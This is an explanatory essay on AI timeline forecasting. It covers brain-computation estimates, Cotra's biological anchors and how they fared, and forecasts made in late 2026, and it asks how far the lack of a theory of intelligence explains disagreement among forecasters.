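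Penrose did try to connect logic with biology. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside neurons, use a quantum process that no computer can reproduce. The process would have to involve new physics, because a conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum effects, if slowly. If experimenters found it in neurons and showed that people needed it to solve a problem no program could solve, that would be strong evidence for a strict limit. They have found no such process so far.

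## Forecasting without a theory, and why timelines differ

None of these arguments shows that a machine could never match a person, which leaves the question of when one will. Forecasts made in November 2026 range from 2027 to 2040 or later. In January 2016, Nikolić attributed such differences "to a big part" to the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence. If he was right, forecasters should disagree mainly about questions that such a theory would answer, and they should change their minds mainly when they learn something about what intelligence is.

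Forecasters have predicted the progress of AI without a theory of biological intelligence. Several of the best known have estimated how much computing the brain does and asked when machines could do as much.

### How much computing a brain does

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain, and scaled up to estimate that the whole brain performs 10 trillion ($10^{13}$) operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around then too. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) reports that supercomputers reached it in 2008. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, but nobody knew how to program human-level AI on it.

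Carlsmith (2020) made a more careful estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

1. Count the brain's signals. A brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate each signal, the brain does the equivalent of about $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second.
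2. Scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did.
3. Use physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second.
4. Estimate how much information the brain's parts send one another, and compare that with the traffic inside a computer.

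Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The estimate covers only the hardware. Getting the right software is harder, and for present AI that means training.

### One lifetime or the whole of evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "anchors" are different ways of estimating this from biology.

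The smallest anchor is the computing one brain does while growing up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach their peak:

$$10^{15} \text{ per second} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

The largest is the computing that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about $10^4$ operations per second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they did $10^{25}$ operations per second. Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, so

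$$10^{25} \text{ per second} \times 10^{16} \text{ seconds} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}.$$

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses thermodynamics to reach a similar figure, $1.79 \times 10^{40}$, but warns that the inputs could vary by many orders of magnitude.

The second anchor is $10^{17}$ times as large as the first, yet both are based on processes that produced a human mind. The choice between them depends on how much of evolution's work a machine would have to repeat. If a simple learning rule and a childhood's experience account for most of human intelligence, the lifetime figure is about right. If the hard part was finding the inborn machinery that lets a child learn so quickly, and engineers have no shortcut to it, the evolution figure is closer. Zador and Byrnes have much the same disagreement about how much of the brain's useful wiring is inborn.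 A theory that settled it could greatly narrow the gap between the two figures, and this is the best evidence for Nikolić's claim.

Cotra doubted both anchors. She raised the lifetime figure about a thousandfold, partly because babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physical objects, and partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She still thought the figure was probably too low, because many companies could already have afforded the investment and none had produced a transformative model. She also thought engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for example by using smaller populations and clearer measures of success.

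She gave most weight to three anchors that combine the size of the brain with measurements of how neural networks learn. In simplified form,

$$\text{operations} = F \times H \times 1{,}700\,P^{0.8}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs on the amount of data a person would absorb in one second. $P$ is the number of weights, and $1{,}700\,P^{0.8}$ is the number of training examples. $H$ is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better. With $F = 10^{16}$ and $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$, the model needs about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ examples. Training then takes $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ operations if the horizon is one second, and $2 \times 10^{38}$ if it is one year.

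Training can check a language model's guess at the next word within a second. Natural selection took whole lifetimes to separate better learners from worse ones, and Cotra suspected that a machine might need similarly long trials to learn as quickly as a person. She called the length of these trials, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought that different intuitions about it were an important reason why people's timelines differed. So in 2020, a question about how intelligence develops drove much of the disagreement, at least among the people she had talked to.

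Under the last anchor, the genome, a model needs only as many weights as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that engineers could build such a compact model without first learning how genes specify a brain or finding something equally good on their own.

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra's combined forecast gave transformative AI about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

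### What happened to the forecast

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two. He compared the method to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Nobody would make this argument, because computers and brains use energy so differently, and he saw no reason to expect them to use computing power more similarly.

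That objection is strong against the lifetime and evolution anchors but weaker against the other four, because Cotra took the number of training examples they require from experiments on neural networks. Holden Karnofsky defended the anchors on his blog Cold Takes as a way to put rough bounds on the date. For example, if the computation in even the largest anchors becomes affordable this century, AI that needs less computation will too.

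In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that she had predicted the boom in AI spending quite well. Her main mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each unit of computing about 30 per cent more productive every year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Including hardware and spending, "effective" computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast, a difference of about 700 times after six years.

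Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 program. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

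This partly supports Yudkowsky, since the mistake was about the growth of knowledge. But forecasters managed to measure that growth, which he had thought would be much harder than measuring computing. He had also expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation obsolete, and Alexander has not seen that happen so far.

Actual training runs show where AI now stands on Cotra's scale. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 2020. Epoch AI gives $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ for Google's PaLM in 2022, and Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Companies do not publish figures for their best models of late 2026. If training computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year after Llama, a large run would now take about $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 800 human lifetimes of brain activity. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods. Methods have since become roughly $3^6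 = 729$ times as efficient, so the figure to compare with the anchors is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which is what the same run would have taken in 2020.

| Anchor | Cotra's median (operations) | Weight | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | $10^{28}$ | 5% | Already passed |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 15% | 2028 |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% | 2030 |
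| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 20% | 2035 |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 2038 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors are too low. AI has passed the lifetime anchor but has not yet had as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was probably too low, as she suspected.

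The last column is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, because reaching the evolution anchor in 2038 would require companies to use about a million times as much computing as they do now, which they almost certainly could not afford. Still, the dates show why the lack of a theory has mattered less than one might expect. When effective computing grows tenfold a year, even a thousandfold error in estimating how much computing intelligence requires shifts the date by only three years. If growth slowed to 30 per cent a year, the same error would shift the date by 26 years, and Nikolić's claim would be much closer to the truth.

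### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, gives the most aggressive of the prominent forecasts. The project also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast's first milestone is an AI so good at research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

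In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer, as he explained two weeks later in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

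The largest survey of the field is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. It predates most of the progress that informed the newer forecasts, so the same people would probably give earlier dates now.

| Who | When | What they expect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
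| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
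| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

The evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. By these figures, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the boldest version of Lifland and colleagues' model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

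This is good evidence that something has changed, but it is too imprecise for a forecast to within a few months. METR's figure of 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. The 80 per cent share is a guess, as METR says.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree about definitions, whether present AI lacks some essential ingredient, how far to trust trends, how much AI will speed up its own development, and how fast people will adopt it. A theory of biological intelligence could settle much of the dispute about a missing ingredient, but it would help less with the others.

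**Definitions.** Grace and colleagues' survey gives the clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median dates for the two are 69 years apart. Different respondents answered each question, but they came from the same pool, so different theories of intelligence can hardly explain the gap. Some of the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland and colleagues also comes from definitions, since an AI could replace a company's researchers years before machines took over nursing and plumbing.

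A theory could help if it showed that abilities arise together, because AI would then reach the milestones at about the same time. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has a vast number of dimensions, people would still have to choose which ones matter, even with a theory. Karnofsky, in another post on Cold Takes, writes that AI researchers have radically different intuitions about which existing systems are impressive. Better definitions and agreed tests would help with these disagreements sooner than a theory of the brain would.

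Someone who thinks AI still lacks a necessary ingredient, such as a third traverse, reference frames or lifelong learning, will expect AGI later than someone who thinks present methods are enough. In 2025, Patel argued that AI's inability to keep learning on the job would hold it back for years. A theory that proved such an ingredient necessary would bring these forecasts closer together. It would not give a date, since engineers might take one year or thirty to build the ingredient. They might also build it by accident, as they did with in-context learning.

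One of Cotra's calculations shows how results can settle such a question first. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and in 2020 no AI could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as people do. Using her formula with an hour-long horizon and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, she estimated that training one to do so would take

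$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}700\,(3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations},$$

at a cost of about $200 million. Companies passed that figure by 2024, but the best models still failed at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra mastered them only in September. The estimate was too low for the models companies actually built, perhaps by a factor of ten to a hundred, although those models also learned a great deal besides games. It was still a useful guess, and nobody needed a new theory of the brain to confirm that machines could acquire the skill.

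**Trust in trends.** METR's "time horizon" measures the longest software tasks that AI can usually complete, and it has been doubling every few months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement about whether each doubling will take less time than the last.

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one working day. Tasks that take a working year are about 250 times as long, or eight doublings away. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would reach them in 32 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, AI would reach them in about 23 months. Eighteen doublings would take six years at the steady rate, but on the accelerating trend any number of doublings would take less than 40 months. Either curve can fit the data so far reasonably well.

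Engineers can use Carnot's formula to calculate how much further the efficiency of a heat engine can rise, and so where a trend in efficiency must level off. A theory of intelligence that set a similar limit would be just as useful to forecasters. No existing theory of the brain sets one, and a limit on brains would not automatically apply to machines.

**Feedback from automated research.** Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development expect the later steps to follow quickly. This assumption can move a forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In November 2026, METR's estimate moved the group back toward its earlier view.

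Measurements inside AI companies can show how much of the research has to wait for experiments, computing or people. A theory of the brain mostly cannot show this, and Nikolić's growth limit is compatible with either much or little of the research having to wait.

**The pace of adoption.** In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hospitals, courts and schools have to decide what to trust a machine with, who is liable for its mistakes and how to rearrange everyone's work. Factories took decades to make similar changes after electric motors became available.

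Two people could therefore agree on exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree by twenty years about when it will transform the economy. No theory of biological intelligence would settle that disagreement, though one might help explain it. Economists and historians of technology are likely to be more useful.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also count against Nikolić's explanation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, mainly because of a faster trend in time horizons and the impressive performance of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The group's timelines became slightly shorter in August and much shorter in November. Neuroscientists had not agreed on a theory of intelligence in the meantime. Patel likewise changed his mind largely because of how fast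 AI had advanced in mathematics.

### Whether the people who build AI are more cautious

Nikolić also observed in 2016 that people who work on AI every day seemed "more conservative" about its future than others. He suggested that they saw too clearly how far AI fell short of what people hoped.

There was some truth in this at the time. When Grace and colleagues first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted human-level AI by 2029. However, Cold Takes notes signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions. If the forecasts of late 2026 are even roughly right, the researchers were much too cautious.

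More recent forecasts show a different pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd was also too cautious, predicting a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, when models had reached 94 per cent by September.

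Over this period, the people closest to AI made bolder and more accurate forecasts than outsiders. Nikolić may still be right about ordinary engineers, since Todd's comparison covers only experts and company leaders. Leaders also have a financial interest in optimism, and theirs may have proved accurate only because progress was unusually fast. Eighteen months of benchmark scores and business results are weak evidence of who will be right about 2040.

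Insiders' boldest claims have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90 per cent of code by then. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which favours bold ones, so its results do not contradict Todd's broader comparison.

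In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary update put it at 75 per cent. Four months later, METR's estimate suggested that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two results concern different quantities, so both can be true, but a forecaster who looked only at the pace of progress would expect a very different 2027 from one who looked only at the research speed-up.
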